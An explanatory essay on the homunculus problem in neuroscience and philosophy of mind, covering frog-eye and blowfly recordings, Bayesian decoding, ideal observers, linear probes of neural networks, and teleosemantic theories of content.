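# The homunculus problem in interpreting neural and network activity

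## What the homunculus problem is

The homunculus problem is a difficulty in explaining how states inside a brain or a machine come to mean anything. It arises when an explanation of seeing or understanding assumes that something further inside does the seeing or understanding. "Homunculus" is Latin for "little man", and here it means an imagined inner observer who understands the signals but whose own understanding goes unexplained. Descartes warned against a version of this mistake in the seventeenth century. The problem comes up today whenever a scientist records an internal state and labels it, whether in a brain or an artificial neural network.

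### A cell in a frog's eye

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibers in the optic nerves of frogs. Each fiber carries spikes, which are brief electrical pulses, from one cell in the retina to the brain. They placed a grey aluminum hemisphere, 14 inches across, in front of the frog's eye and used a magnet to slide small objects over its inner surface.

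One group of fibers, which the experimenters named net convexity detectors, was highly selective. Changing the room lighting produced no spikes, and neither did the straight edge of a large dark shape. A fiber did fire when a small dark object moved into its patch of the visual field, and it kept firing if the object stopped there. The experimenters then waved a color photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, and the fiber did not respond. It responded strongly when they placed a fly-sized object on the photograph and moved only the object, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

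The recordings fit "small dark thing moving against its background" as well as they fit "fly", and perhaps they fit "food" equally well. A frog will leap at a dangled scrap of meat or any other small moving thing, and it will starve among dead insects that lie still. Even so, the experimenters admit that they wanted to call these fibers "bug perceivers", in a passage reproduced in Active Archives' blog post *A system for detecting an accessible bug*. What a signal is about, which philosophers call its content, determines what counts as an error. Firing at the meat is an error if the spikes mean "fly", but not if they mean "small moving thing". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, report that the content of the frog's prey signals is still in dispute.

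Spikes that mean something to an experimenter may not mean the same thing to the rest of the brain. Lettvin and colleagues compare the eye to a man who watches the clouds and reports them in code to a weather station. Anyone who can also see his part of the sky can easily work out the code. The experimenters could do this because they moved the objects and listened to the fiber. The rest of the frog's brain receives the spikes but has no separate view of the objects to check them against.

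### Encoding, decoding and a worked example

Encoding describes how a signal depends on the world, for example how likely a cell is to fire when a fly is present. Decoding goes from the signal back to the world, so it asks how likely it is that a fly is present, given that the cell fired. A decoder is a rule that a scientist builds to estimate a stimulus from a signal. Both ideas carry over to artificial neural networks, where the signal is an activation, the list of numbers that one layer computes for a given input.

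Suppose, with invented figures, that a scientist shows a frog many flies and many drifting leaves and counts how often one cell fires.

| | Cell fires | Cell stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Leaf | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The table describes encoding. To decode, the scientist also needs to know how common flies are. Say that out of 100 objects drifting past, 10 are flies and 90 are leaves. The cell fires at 8 of the flies and at 18 of the leaves, which makes 26 firings, and 8 of those 26 are for flies. The probability of a fly, given a spike, is therefore 8/26, or 0.31. Where half the objects are flies, the cell fires at 40 flies and 10 leaves, and the probability rises to 40/50, or 0.8. This is Bayes' rule:

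P(fly | fires) = P(fires | fly) × P(fly) / P(fires)

The cell behaves the same way in both ponds. Only the number of flies differs, and the scientist has to get that number from a source other than the cell.

A second quantity, mutual information, measures how much the signal reduces uncertainty about the stimulus. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With flies and leaves equally common, the scientist starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After checking the cell, the scientist faces odds of 0.8 to 0.2, in favor of a fly if it fired and of a leaf if it did not. The uncertainty left over is

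0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.72 bits

so the cell has supplied 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

Swapping the names, so that every fly is recorded as a leaf and every leaf as a fly, switches the rows of the table but leaves the mutual information at 0.28 bits. Mutual information measures how reliably the signal goes with one kind of thing rather than another, regardless of which kind is which, so it cannot show that a signal is mistaken. Baker and colleagues describe a similar case in humans. A person puts on prism glasses that flip the incoming image and at first reaches left for objects on the right. Statistically, the visual system carries as much information about where things are as it did before. The amount of information therefore doesn't support saying that the visual system misrepresents where the object is, even though that is the natural way to explain the bad reach.

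The scientist also made the table, by choosing two kinds of object, sorting each trial into one of them, and counting. A different scientist might have chosen "edible" and "inedible", or "moving" and "still", and got different figures from the same spikes. The frog has no such table. Evolution may have built something equivalent into its wiring, but the evidence for that would have to come from studying the wiring.

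### The regress

If the scientist's table does not give the spikes a meaning for the frog, the obvious move is to look for something inside the frog that does. The trouble then unfolds like this:

1. A spike is only a voltage pulse. For it to mean "fly", something must take it to mean "fly", so it needs an interpreter.
2. The interpreter is inside the frog's head. It never meets the fly; it has only signals to go on, and its understanding of them consists in further internal states of its own.
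3. Those states are signals too. By the first step, they need an interpreter.
4. That interpreter has inner states as well, and so on without end.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett stated the premise behind the first step in 1978: "something is a representation only for or to someone". *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) quotes the remark in its history of the argument. In his work on vision, Descartes told readers not to imagine a second pair of eyes in the brain looking at the pictures on the retina. He then reintroduced an inner observer by suggesting that the soul could look at them.

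Ryle's best-known regress, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), concerns intelligent action. He argued against the belief that acting intelligently means first considering a suitable rule and then carrying it out, as if a chef had to recite the recipe inwardly before cooking. But a person can also consider rules well or badly, because they must pick a fitting one out of thousands and see how it applies to the case. If every intelligent act required a prior act of considering a rule, then considering that rule intelligently would require another prior act, and so on, so nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that an action is intelligent because of how the agent performs it, regardless of what came before.

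A later chapter of *The Concept of Mind* applies the same reasoning to perception, and this version is the closest to the frog case. Some philosophers held that catching a glimpse of a horse race is, strictly, observing a private patchwork of colors. Ryle pointed out that observing anything involves having a sensation, so observing the patchwork must involve a further sensation, which the theory has to treat as observing yet another private object. If a defender answered that the inner observing needs no sensation, Ryle's reply was that the theory would then explain having a sensation as not having one. He thought the mistake was to treat the ingredients of observation as little observations, which is as absurd as calling each stitch in a garment a very small garment.

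Anthony Kenny, who named the homunculus fallacy in 1971, was more concerned with language. Words such as "sees" and "knows" apply to whole people and to things that behave like people. Kenny objected to applying them recklessly to brains, parts of brains or electrical systems. He regarded the idea of a little man in the head as only the crudest result of this misuse. He granted that the misuse is not strictly a fallacy, but said it leads to fallacious arguments, such as the argument that if a person knows something, the person's brain knows it too.

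In 1991, Dennett coined the phrase "Cartesian theater" for the idea of a place in the brain where everything comes together and is shown to an audience. He used it to criticize scientists and philosophers who have given up Descartes's soul but still assume the brain has a place where it would watch.

Balderas Rosas treats these as separate faults: a misapplied word, an empty explanation, and a hidden commitment to a mind apart from the body. The separation is useful because fixing one fault may not fix another. A neuroscientist who writes that a cell "sees" the fly has misused a word by Kenny's standard, but the account may be good once the word is removed. Someone else may avoid every such word and still offer an empty explanation, a theory that works only if an unmentioned party understands the signals. The empty explanation is the more serious fault here.

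### When a regress is vicious

Some infinite regresses are harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the example of the natural numbers, where every number has a successor and few people object. A series of events, each with an earlier cause, is more troubling because there are independent reasons to think that past time is finite. The homunculus regress is objectionable for a similar reason. A frog's retina has about half a million output cells, and there is no room behind them for an infinite line of observers.

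The deeper complaint is that an infinite regress can leave something unexplained, which the encyclopedia illustrates with a bag of sugar. Anne borrows the bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on forever. We can explain where each person got the bag, but Anne has gained a bag that nobody has lost, and we still can't explain how there came to be any sugar in the chain. Some philosophers, including Ricki Bliss, conclude that whether such a regress is vicious depends on what it was meant to explain. It can explain each item (a local explanation) without explaining why there are any such items at all (a global one).

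Suppose a physiologist asks why a cell in the frog's midbrain fired, and the answer mentions a cell in the retina. The retinal cell's firing has its own causes, but the answer can be good without tracing them back to the beginning. If the question is instead how any signal comes to mean anything, appealing to an inner interpreter starts a vicious regress, because each new interpreter must already have the kind of meaning that needs explaining. The regress can be avoided only if some signals have content without anything inside interpreting them, or if interpretation comes down to something that is not itself an act of understanding. Dennett took the second option, dividing the inner observer into ever simpler parts until a mechanism could do their work.

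### Carried, useful, usable and used

Much of the confusion over what a signal means comes from conflating different things that an experiment might show. Baker and colleagues distinguish four of these.

A state carries information about something if the two are statistically related. The 0.28 bits show only that such a relation exists. By this standard, they note, a person's heart rate represents excitement.

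The information is useful if it is relevant to the system's goals. For example, the texture of a maze's walls doesn't help a rat find its way through, unless the rat might climb out.

Information is in a usable format if a reader could exploit it. A reader, which philosophers often call a consumer, is a part of the system itself that receives a signal and does something because of it. The output of the human retina carries information about which object is in view, but in a form too tangled for any simple reader to extract. Later stages of the visual system put this information into a format from which a simple reader can pick out the object, though they cannot add information about the object that the retina failed to pass on, and they generally lose some. Whether a format is usable depends on the reader, just as an encrypted file is useless to anyone without the key.

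A brain or network uses the information in one of its states if that state causally affects later processing or behavior. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many of its neurons carry information about the direction. Researchers single out the motion-sensitive visual area MT partly because interfering with its activity changes the monkey's choices.

Two kinds of experiment correspond to the last two of these. The first is a probe, a decoder trained on a network's activations. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A successful linear probe shows that information is present in a simple format, assuming that the parts of the network that read the activations can compute such a sum. It doesn't show that any of them does. Showing that normally requires the second kind of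 experiment, an intervention, in which a researcher changes a signal from outside to see what changes downstream. Sometimes behavior alone is suggestive. Frogs reportedly hunt cardboard cutouts that share a worm's general shape and movement just as they hunt worms, which suggests that they use only the features the two have in common. Baker and colleagues caution that frogs might handle such artificial prey by a different mechanism.

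They do not rank these standards, because an engineer comparing two networks and a physiologist explaining a frog's leap need different ones. They also do not think that showing a signal is used settles what it represents. The frog's prey signals help produce the leap, but they could still represent "fly", "food" or "small moving thing".

### The same question for a trained network

A trained image classifier can take the place of the frog in this example. A researcher shows it photographs, records the activations in a middle layer, and finds that a probe can distinguish pictures with flies from those without. The researcher supplies the label "fly", as in the table, and the next layer receives only a list of unlabeled numbers. Intervening is far easier than in an animal because the researcher can read every activation exactly and change any of them, but the question of what the numbers mean,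 and to whom, is the same.

There are four main answers to the question of what gives a signal its meaning. The first is that decoding recovers the meaning, so a good enough decoder has found it. The second is that a signal means what downstream parts of the system use it for. The third is that meaning lies in the pattern of relations among signals, so no single activation means anything by itself. The fourth is that the scientist supplies the meaning, a view closely tied to recent attacks on the idea of a neural code.

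## The view that decoding recovers what a signal says

The first answer is that a signal's content is whatever an observer could work out from the signal alone. In the late 1980s, a group of physicists and biologists at Berkeley and Groningen developed a stronger version of this view by asking what an observer could infer without seeing the stimulus. A cruder version, in which a scientist decodes a frog's optic nerve, is easy to dismiss because the scientist already knows what is in front of the frog.

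### The organism's problem

Physiologists had mostly studied encoding by presenting a stimulus many times and averaging the responses to get a firing rate. Bialek, Rieke and colleagues (1989), in *Reading a Neural Code*, argued that an animal faces nearly the opposite task. It must estimate an unknown, changing stimulus from a short stretch of spikes that it receives only once. A firing rate is an average over repeated trials or over many identical cells, and the animal may have neither. They wrote that an account of coding by firing rates is therefore of no use unless it explains how the animal could estimate those rates from its own spikes.

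Their test case was H1, a single cell in the blowfly's visual system that responds to horizontal motion across a wide field of view. H1 appears to be essential to the loop that keeps the fly on course. A blowfly chasing another fly can correct its course within 30 milliseconds, and H1 fires at most 100 to 200 times a second, so the correction depends on at most about six spikes. Only a handful of neurons handle horizontal motion, so the fly cannot average over a large number of cells.

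### Reconstructing the motion

The fly faced a screen showing a random pattern. Every half millisecond, the experimenters shifted the pattern sideways by a random step while recording H1's spikes. The stimulus, s(t), was the pattern's angular velocity. H1 fires more for motion from back to front and less for the reverse, and a fly covers both directions by combining signals from its two eyes. To imitate the second eye, the experimenters also played the motion in mirror image and counted those spikes as negative.

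To get from spikes to velocity, they let every spike contribute a copy of one fixed curve, or filter, F, and added up the copies:

s_est(t) = F(t − t₁) + F(t − t₂) + F(t − t₃) + …

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the spike times. A spike comes after the motion that caused it, so F mostly covers the moments before a spike. Suppose F is 20 degrees per second at 20 milliseconds before a spike and 5 degrees per second at 35 milliseconds before. If one spike comes 20 milliseconds after a given moment and another comes 35 milliseconds after it, the estimate for that moment is 20 + 5 = 25 degrees per second.

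The shape of F came from the data. The experimenters chose the curve that made the total squared error as small as possible:

χ² = ∫ |s(t) − s_est(t)|² dt

The solution resembles the slope of a regression line, worked out separately for each frequency ω:

F(ω) = ⟨s(ω) R*(ω)⟩ / ⟨|R(ω)|²⟩

R(ω) is the spike train broken down into frequencies, the star marks the complex conjugate, and the angle brackets mark averages over the recordings. The numerator measures how closely the stimulus and the spikes vary together, and the denominator measures how much the spikes vary by themselves.

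A fly cannot use future spikes, so the experimenters also fitted a filter that used only past spikes. This filter's estimates have to lag behind the stimulus. With a lag of 10 milliseconds, they carried essentially no information. They improved as the lag increased to about 40 milliseconds, which is close to the fly's reaction time, and then leveled off.

The reconstruction followed the true velocity well, including on a stretch of recording not used in the fitting. Adding terms for pairs of spikes improved it almost not at all. From one second of H1's spikes, an observer could judge a slow side-to-side movement to 0.01 degrees, although the fly's photoreceptors are 1.35 degrees apart. The group published a fuller account in *Science* in 1991. *Physical principles in neural coding and computation* (2007), Princeton University's guide to the group's papers, gives the errors in that account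 as about 0.06 degrees over 30 milliseconds, roughly a twentieth of the receptor spacing.

The 1991 reconstruction captured 64 bits per second about the motion. This is a minimum, because a decoder can lose information in the spikes but can't add any. In *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains* (1998), Strong, Koberle and colleagues measured the information in H1's spikes without a decoder. They compared how much its spike trains varied overall with how much they varied when the same stimulus was repeated. They found up to 90 bits per second, within a factor of two of the most that such spike trains could carry.

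### Why the accuracy matters

A critic could object that the decoder returned velocity only because the experimenters varied nothing else about the pattern. The best reply comes from physics. The fly's small lenses blur the image and photons arrive at random, which limits how well anything behind those lenses could judge motion. Bialek (2026) estimates in *Optimization principles, revisited* that H1 performs within a factor of two of that limit over a reasonable range of frequencies, even though the cell is four layers of neurons away from the receptors and every layer could have added noise. A circuit that loses so little information about horizontal velocity probably did not get that way by accident, which makes velocity more than a label that the experimenters happened to try.

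This is an argument from good design, and such arguments have a poor reputation in biology. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned that a feature can look made for a purpose when it is a by-product of something else. Bialek takes this as a caution and says that the task must also be shown to be hard, since near-perfect performance means little if a random mechanism would do almost as well. For example, he calculated that receptors scattered at random across an eye capture only a few percent less information than receptors in a perfect grid. Nobody has shown that a random mechanism would do nearly as well at estimating motion, where the circuit has to combine signals from about a thousand receptors.

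Two other fly researchers, Anne-Kathrin Warzecha and Martin Egelhaaf, questioned the accuracy itself. They held that H1 is imprecise about the kinds of motion that matter to behavior, and that a good reconstruction does not measure the neuron's precision. *Real time encoding of motion*, a reply from proponents of reconstruction, disputes both points. Later outdoor experiments bear on the first point. Experimenters moved flies along paths copied from real acrobatic flights, and the timing of H1's spikes could be reproducible to about a tenth of a millisecond, according to Princeton University's guide. H1's spikes therefore seem to be precise in near-natural conditions, whatever the fly does with them.

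### The homunculus as ideal observer

In their 1997 book *Spikes*, the four experimenters call the observer a homunculus. They ask the reader to imagine it sitting in the brain, receiving only the spike train, and having to guess what is happening outside. The statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote in his review of the book, *Cells That Go ping, or, The Value of the Three-Bit Spike* (1998), that there are no homunculi, but that one part of the brain has in effect the same problem when it uses information from another.

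The homunculus in *Spikes* stands for a calculation, which engineers and psychologists call an ideal observer. It takes the probability of each possible stimulus given the spikes and reports the answer that does best by a stated rule. It has no understanding to explain, unlike the homunculus of the regress, which is objectionable because its understanding goes unexplained. Eyherabide (2016), in *Neural Stochastic Codes, Encoding and Decoding*, lists "ideal homunculus" as one of the names for such a decoder.

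The rule affects the answer. Suppose that after a certain burst of spikes the velocity is 10 degrees per second with probability 0.7 and 30 degrees per second with probability 0.3. An observer who wants to be exactly right as often as possible should answer 10. An observer who wants the smallest squared error should answer with the average, weighted by probability:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 degrees per second

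The spikes and the probabilities are the same in both cases. If a signal's content is what the ideal observer reports, it depends partly on which errors count as worse, and the spikes do not determine that.

The ideal observer works well, though, for measuring what information is available. No system that receives the same spikes can do better on average by the chosen rule, even if nothing in the brain resembles the calculation. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* (2013) defines the observer as a set of operations the experimenter uses to decode, and Lance Nizami, a critic of information theory in perception research, has charged that the homunculus is really the laboratory. His charge doesn't change the limit on performance, but it is a reason not to treat the observer's output as what the spikes mean to the fly.

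### Ruling out a code

The bound can show that a proposed code is wrong. Suppose a mouse gets 80 percent of its choices right in a visual task, and a scientist proposes that its brain uses only the number of spikes from each cell, not their timing. If an ideal observer given only the counts gets 70 percent right, the proposal is wrong, because no brain using only the counts could do better than the ideal observer. If an ideal observer also given the timing gets 85 percent right, a code that includes timing remains possible.

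Jacobs and colleagues (2009), in *Ruling out and ruling in neural codes*, ran this test on the mouse retina. They recorded from all the output cells the animal uses for a task, analyzed the spikes over the same length of time as the animal does, and decoded them optimally. Spike counts could not account for the animal's performance, so they concluded that the brain must use a finer code.

Each of those precautions is needed. If the experimenters miss some of the cells or cut the recording short, the ideal observer has less information than the mouse and may fail for that reason alone. The decoder must also be at least as good as the animal's own. In an experiment described in *Closed-Loop Estimation of Retinal Network Sensitivity by Local Empirical Linearization* (2018), a linear decoder read the activity of retinal cells very well but still fell far short of the optimum, so the failure of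 a linear decoder rules out little.

The cells also have to behave as they do in a working animal. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* (2023) reports a median of 0.3 bits per spike in awake mice, against 2.3 bits in retinas kept outside the body, mainly because the awake cells fired much more. The awake cells carried slightly more information per second. A test of spike counts could give different results in the two conditions.

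A code that passes is only a candidate, and *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* (2025) calls for causal evidence before it is treated as established.

### Who has the probabilities?

An ideal observer needs the probability of each stimulus given the spikes. Experimenters can calculate this with Bayes' rule after measuring how likely the spikes are given each stimulus and how common each stimulus is. *Spikes* says repeatedly that the homunculus or the neurons must do the same. Shalizi objects, in a note on The Bactra Review's *Spikes* page, that a homunculus who has only ever received spikes doesn't know how likely those spikes are given a fly or a leaf, and a cell knows even less, so Bayes' rule would be useless to either. He compares the mistake to what William James called the psychologist's fallacy, in which psychologists attribute their own point of view to the person they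 are studying.

Shalizi suggests that only natural selection can, in effect, take account of both sets of probabilities. Frogs whose brains treated small moving black dots as food would have eaten better. Over many generations, selection could tune both the firing of the cells and the frog's response to it, without anything inside the frog needing to represent a probability.

Research on the fly has since given this suggestion some support. With a clean image, the way to compute velocity is to divide the change in brightness over time by the change in brightness across space:

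v = −(∂I/∂t) / (∂I/∂x)

This calculation fails badly when the image is noisy, because the denominator is often close to zero, so small errors in it greatly change the result. Bialek and Marc Potters showed in 1994 that as noise increases, the best estimate becomes a cruder one, the product of the signals from neighboring receptors. Biologists had proposed such a multiplying circuit in the 1950s to explain how insects respond to motion. It makes a systematic error, because its velocity estimate quadruples when the contrast of the scene doubles.

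Whether multiplying is a good strategy for a fly depends on what flies usually see, which the theorists had to guess in 1994. Bialek's colleagues have since built a camera that copies the blur and pixel layout of a fly's eye, and carried it through the woods while sensors recorded how fast it was turning. Bialek could then compute the best estimate of turning speed directly from those data. That estimate behaved like the multiplying circuit for most of what the camera recorded. So a fly that only multiplied neighboring signals would come close to the ideal observer's answer in the woods without knowing anything about probability. Researchers still have to compare the predictions in detail with the responses of motion-sensitive neurons.

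But selection can't explain all the tuning. In his lectures *Thinking about the brain*, Bialek points out that people adjust their threshold for reporting a faint signal when an experimenter makes the signal more or less common, even if nobody tells them about the change. He also describes toads hunting in very dim light, where the retina responds so slowly that a toad aiming at what it sees should strike behind a moving target. The toads held back for the first few trials and then struck accurately, apparently because they had learned how fast the target moved. Animals seem to learn something about probabilities within a lifetime, but this doesn't show that a neuron applies Bayes' rule.

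H1 rescales its response within a single experiment when the velocities become more varied, so that it signals velocity relative to the recent range. This uses a limited number of spikes efficiently, but the same burst can then accompany a slow movement in a calm scene and a fast one in a turbulent scene. A decoder fitted in one scene would misestimate the velocity in the other unless it also had information about the scene. A reader inside the fly has the same difficulty and may need other signals to resolve it.

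### The observer's perspective and the animal's

In *A new perspective on representational problems* (2005), the philosopher Chris Eliasmith turned the method into a theory of content. Encoding describes a cell from what he calls the observer's perspective, and decoding describes it from the animal's. An observer gets information from both the animal's receptors and the observer's own senses, while the animal has only its receptors. A perspective in this sense doesn't require consciousness, and Eliasmith is willing to attribute one to a single neuron.

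Eliasmith argues that most neuroscientists and philosophers have taken the observer's perspective, and that this affects what they say a cell represents. Suppose an experimenter shows a monkey a face turned 45 degrees from center, and a face-selective cell fires. The experimenter knows the angle, so will be inclined to say that the cell represents a face at 45 degrees. But odd lighting may have made the cell fire at a rate that usually goes with a face at 50 degrees. In that case, Eliasmith says, the content for the animal is a mistaken hypothesis about the world, that there is a face at 50 degrees.

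Eliasmith's account improves on mutual information alone, which could not supply a notion of error. It separates the cause of a response on one occasion from what the response is generally associated with. He says a neuron's content concerns the causes on which its responses depend most strongly across all conditions. For H1 this is horizontal velocity. If a row of lights flashes in quick succession and H1 fires as though something were moving, the response refers to the flashes. Its content is still that something is moving at a certain speed, so H1 has misrepresented the flashes.

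The theory needs to restrict which causes can count as what a neuron represents. H1 gets all its information about the world through the photoreceptors that feed it, so its responses depend on them at least as strongly as on anything outside the fly. Without a restriction, the theory would imply that H1 represents the state of the fly's own eye.

Eliasmith also concedes that nobody can literally take the animal's perspective. He recommends what is "still technically a third person perspective", with the scientist's inferences limited to what comes through the animal's receptors. But to find out which stimuli go with which responses, the scientist first has to decide which stimuli to show and what to measure, and then record both the stimuli and the responses. The decoder can work from the responses alone only after someone with access to the stimuli has set it up.

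### The same move in a network

Training a linear probe on a network involves almost the same steps as the fly experiment. The activations correspond to the spikes, the probe's weights to the filter, and the researcher's label to the measured velocity. In both cases, the researcher fits the decoder to known answers and then tests it on held-out data.

The ideal-observer argument is weaker for networks, because most have no equivalent of photon noise and the same picture normally produces the same activations every time. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out nearly anything about the picture from an early layer, just as it could from the picture itself, so the bound would rule out very little. A probe is interesting because it is simple. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, make the same point about brains, noting that if a linear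 decoder succeeds, a single downstream neuron with enough of the right inputs could also read the information.

They add two cautions that apply equally to probes, the first about the test data. A decoder trained to tell one photograph of a cat from one of a dog should succeed even on signals from the retina, because any two pictures produce different patterns there. Only success on photographs of new cats and dogs suggests that the signals separate the categories.

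The second concerns the decoder's weights. Suppose one measurement contains the signal plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best decoder subtracts the noise-only measurement from the other, which leaves the signal. It therefore gives a large weight to a measurement that contains none of the signal, so a large weight is no evidence that a unit stands for the decoded property.

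Kriegeskorte and Douglas also state that a decoder may count as a model of the brain's own computation only if it runs in the causal direction, from the signal to later stages and finally to movement. Reconstructing the stimulus runs the other way. If the brain's next step were to recover the input, it would be hard to see why the brain had not simply copied the input to begin with.

By this standard, the H1 reconstruction measures what the spikes carry, while the fly's own decoder would have to take H1's spikes and produce a turn. The same filter might also predict steering well, because a fly that corrects for unwanted rotation needs something close to the velocity of that rotation. But the reconstruction experiment did not measure steering, so it cannot show this. In a network, the equivalent of the fly's decoder would be a mapping from the activations to the next layer or to the output,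 without the researcher's label. For Kriegeskorte and Douglas, a pattern of activity represents something if its function is to convey that information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behavior.

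## The view that downstream use fixes meaning

The second answer is that a signal's meaning depends on its effects rather than its causes. On this view, a frog cell's spikes get their meaning from how downstream parts of the frog respond to them, and a scientist's decoder is at best a stand-in for those parts. This requires readers inside the head, which seems to bring back the homunculus, so defenders of the view have to explain how something in a brain can respond to a signal without understanding it.

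### Readers that understand nothing

Dennett set out his way of ending the regress in *Brainstorms* (1978). Suppose a theory says that a frog catches flies because it contains a clever prey-catcher that spots food and aims the tongue. This explains almost nothing, but the theorist can replace the prey-catcher with a team in which one member locates small moving objects, another watches for large shadows, and another turns the head. Each member has a narrower job and needs less intelligence than the prey-catcher did. The theorist then splits up each job in turn, until a simple mechanism can do whatever is left.

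The lowest level of such a theory could be a single nerve cell. Suppose that a cell triggers the frog's strike and, again with invented figures, that each active prey fiber adds 1 to its total, a fiber that responds to large shadows subtracts 3, and the cell fires if the total reaches 2.

- Two prey fibers active: 1 + 1 = 2, so the cell fires.
- Three prey fibers and the shadow fiber active: 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0, so the cell stays silent.

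In effect, the cell weighs food against danger. It does this by adding electrical currents, and it would add them the same way whatever they stood for. The regress stops here because adding currents is a physical process that needs no interpreter.

William Lycan, who developed this approach in the 1980s under the name homuncular functionalism, objected to treating the mind as software and the brain as hardware with no levels in between. A cell is a simple component of a circuit and is itself an organized system of molecules. The reader of a signal can therefore be a cell, a circuit or a whole brain region, depending on what needs explaining.

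Edwards (2016), in *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input*, defends inner receivers more directly. Critics say that moving the problem of perception from the whole brain to a part of it leaves the problem unchanged and leads to a regress. Edwards replies that if the problem is the same, the whole brain must face the regress too. Since brains do perceive, the problem has a solution, and that solution may also apply to a part of the brain. The argument removes an objection to inner receivers, but explaining how they work still requires something like Dennett's method.

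Edwards also explains why a theory's choice of reader matters. Suppose 73,456 out of a million cells in the visual cortex are active. No cell receives the whole pattern, though an experimenter may regard it as one representation of a scene. A cell in the temporal lobe might have inputs from 6,228 of the million, and a cell in the frontal lobe from 18,992. Similarly, a row of active cells may form the shape of a tree trunk on the surface of the cortex, but the shape has no effect because no part of the brain receives information about where those cells are.

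Edwards disagrees with most defenders of use about what a reader's output contributes to meaning. He argues that meaning lies in the inputs as they arrive, because a reader has access to its inputs but not to its effects on the world. But a use theory claims only that those effects help determine what the signal is about, which could be true even if the reader is a cell that knows nothing about them.

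### A neuron with no axon

Physiologists have reached similar conclusions by thinking about their own recordings. In *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, deCharms and Zador (2000) hold that a representation has both content, which is the information a decoder could get from the signal, and function, which is the signal's effect on thought and behavior.

deCharms and Zador imagine two neurons in the motion area MT that respond identically to every stimulus. One has no axon, the fiber that carries a neuron's spikes to other cells. An experimenter could decode the same motion from either neuron, but the one without an axon affects nothing. They conclude that this neuron represents motion only for the experimenter. They also describe the reverse case, a pacemaker neuron that fires ten times a second whatever the animal sees or does. The circuit fails without it, so it has a function,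 but its steady spikes carry no information about the stimulus or the movement.

An experimenter can use random noise to tell the two MT neurons apart without surgery. If a neuron drives behavior, its chance fluctuations should correlate with the animal's choices. The fluctuations of a neuron with no axon should correlate less with those choices. This works only if the two neurons have different noise. If their signals are identical, the experimenter has to intervene.

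In another of deCharms and Zador's examples, what a neuron's signal means depends on how the brain is using it at the time. The neuron responds in detail to complex sounds, but while the animal sleeps, its only effect is to trigger a startle at any loud noise. They say that for the sleeping animal the signal indicates only that a loud noise has begun. It follows that the same spikes lose most of their meaning when the animal falls asleep and regain it when it wakes.

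Cariani and Baker (2022), in *Time Is of the Essence*, apply a similar standard to neural codes. They count a pattern of activity as a code only if the rest of the nervous system uses it to achieve something, and call it a "candidate code" until there is evidence of that use. This standard excludes the neuron with no axon, but it doesn't determine what the other neuron's spikes are about.

### What a signal is for

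Most philosophers who explain content by use appeal to what a signal is for, which doesn't change quickly. A heart that has stopped is still for pumping blood, because pumping blood is why animals have hearts. Since something can have a function of this kind and fail to perform it, a signal with such a function could be wrong. Theories that explain content this way are called teleosemantic, and they assign different contents to the frog's signal.

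Fred Dretske began with a strict definition of information. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), a signal carries the information that a fly is present only if the probability of a fly, given the signal, is 1. For the frog cell in the worked example, that probability was 0.31 in one pond and 0.8 in the other, so its signal wouldn't carry this information in either. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) likewise contrasts information, which can't be false, with representation, which depends on a function and may be false.

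To allow for error, Dretske proposed a learning period, during which an animal's signal comes to occur only when a fly is present. If a leaf later sets off the signal, the signal is false. Jerry Fodor objected that if a leaf drifting past during the learning period would have set off the signal, then the signal only ever carried the information "fly or leaf". *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes Dretske's project as the most sustained attempt to build representation out of information, and also locates its difficulty in the learning period.

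Dretske later relied more on function. He argued that learning puts a signal in control of a movement because of what the signal indicates, and that this gives the signal the function of indicating that thing. Frogs are born with much of their prey-catching circuitry, so the account fits them poorly. If it does apply, the cell's most likely content is "small dark moving thing", since that is what the cell indicates most reliably.

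Ruth Millikan starts from the signal's reader, which she calls the "consumer". She asks what had to be true in the past for the consumer to do the job that natural selection preserved it for. The frog's striking and swallowing machinery kept frogs alive only when the thing they struck was nourishing, whatever its size or color. The spikes therefore mean something like "food there now", although the retina can't detect nourishment as such.

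Karen Neander looks instead at the part that produces the signal. Physiologists explain prey capture by describing how cells pick out size, shape and movement, and Neander wants a signal's content to fit into such explanations. On her theory, the retina's function is to respond to properties it can detect, so the cell's signal means "small dark moving thing". A frog that swallows a lead pellet has therefore seen it correctly, though the pellet happens not to be food.

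In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea bases his theory on what he calls task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces reliably in varied conditions and that natural selection, learning or something similar has stabilized. A signal's content is the information that directly explains how the system achieves such an outcome. Frogs kept striking because striking fed them, and the link between the spikes and food explains this directly. The link with darkness explains it only because dark things were often food, so Shea's test seems to favor "food" as the content.

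The theories disagree about which events are errors. The table applies them to a small dark scrap of meat on a string and to a paper dot moving the same way. The last row gives the experimenters' everyday label for comparison.

| Account | What the spikes mean | Cell fires at the meat | Cell fires at the paper dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Food | Correct | Error |
| Shea | Probably food | Correct | Error |
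| Neander | Small dark moving thing | Correct | Correct |
| Dretske | Probably small dark moving thing | Correct | Correct |
| Everyday label | Fly | Error | Error |

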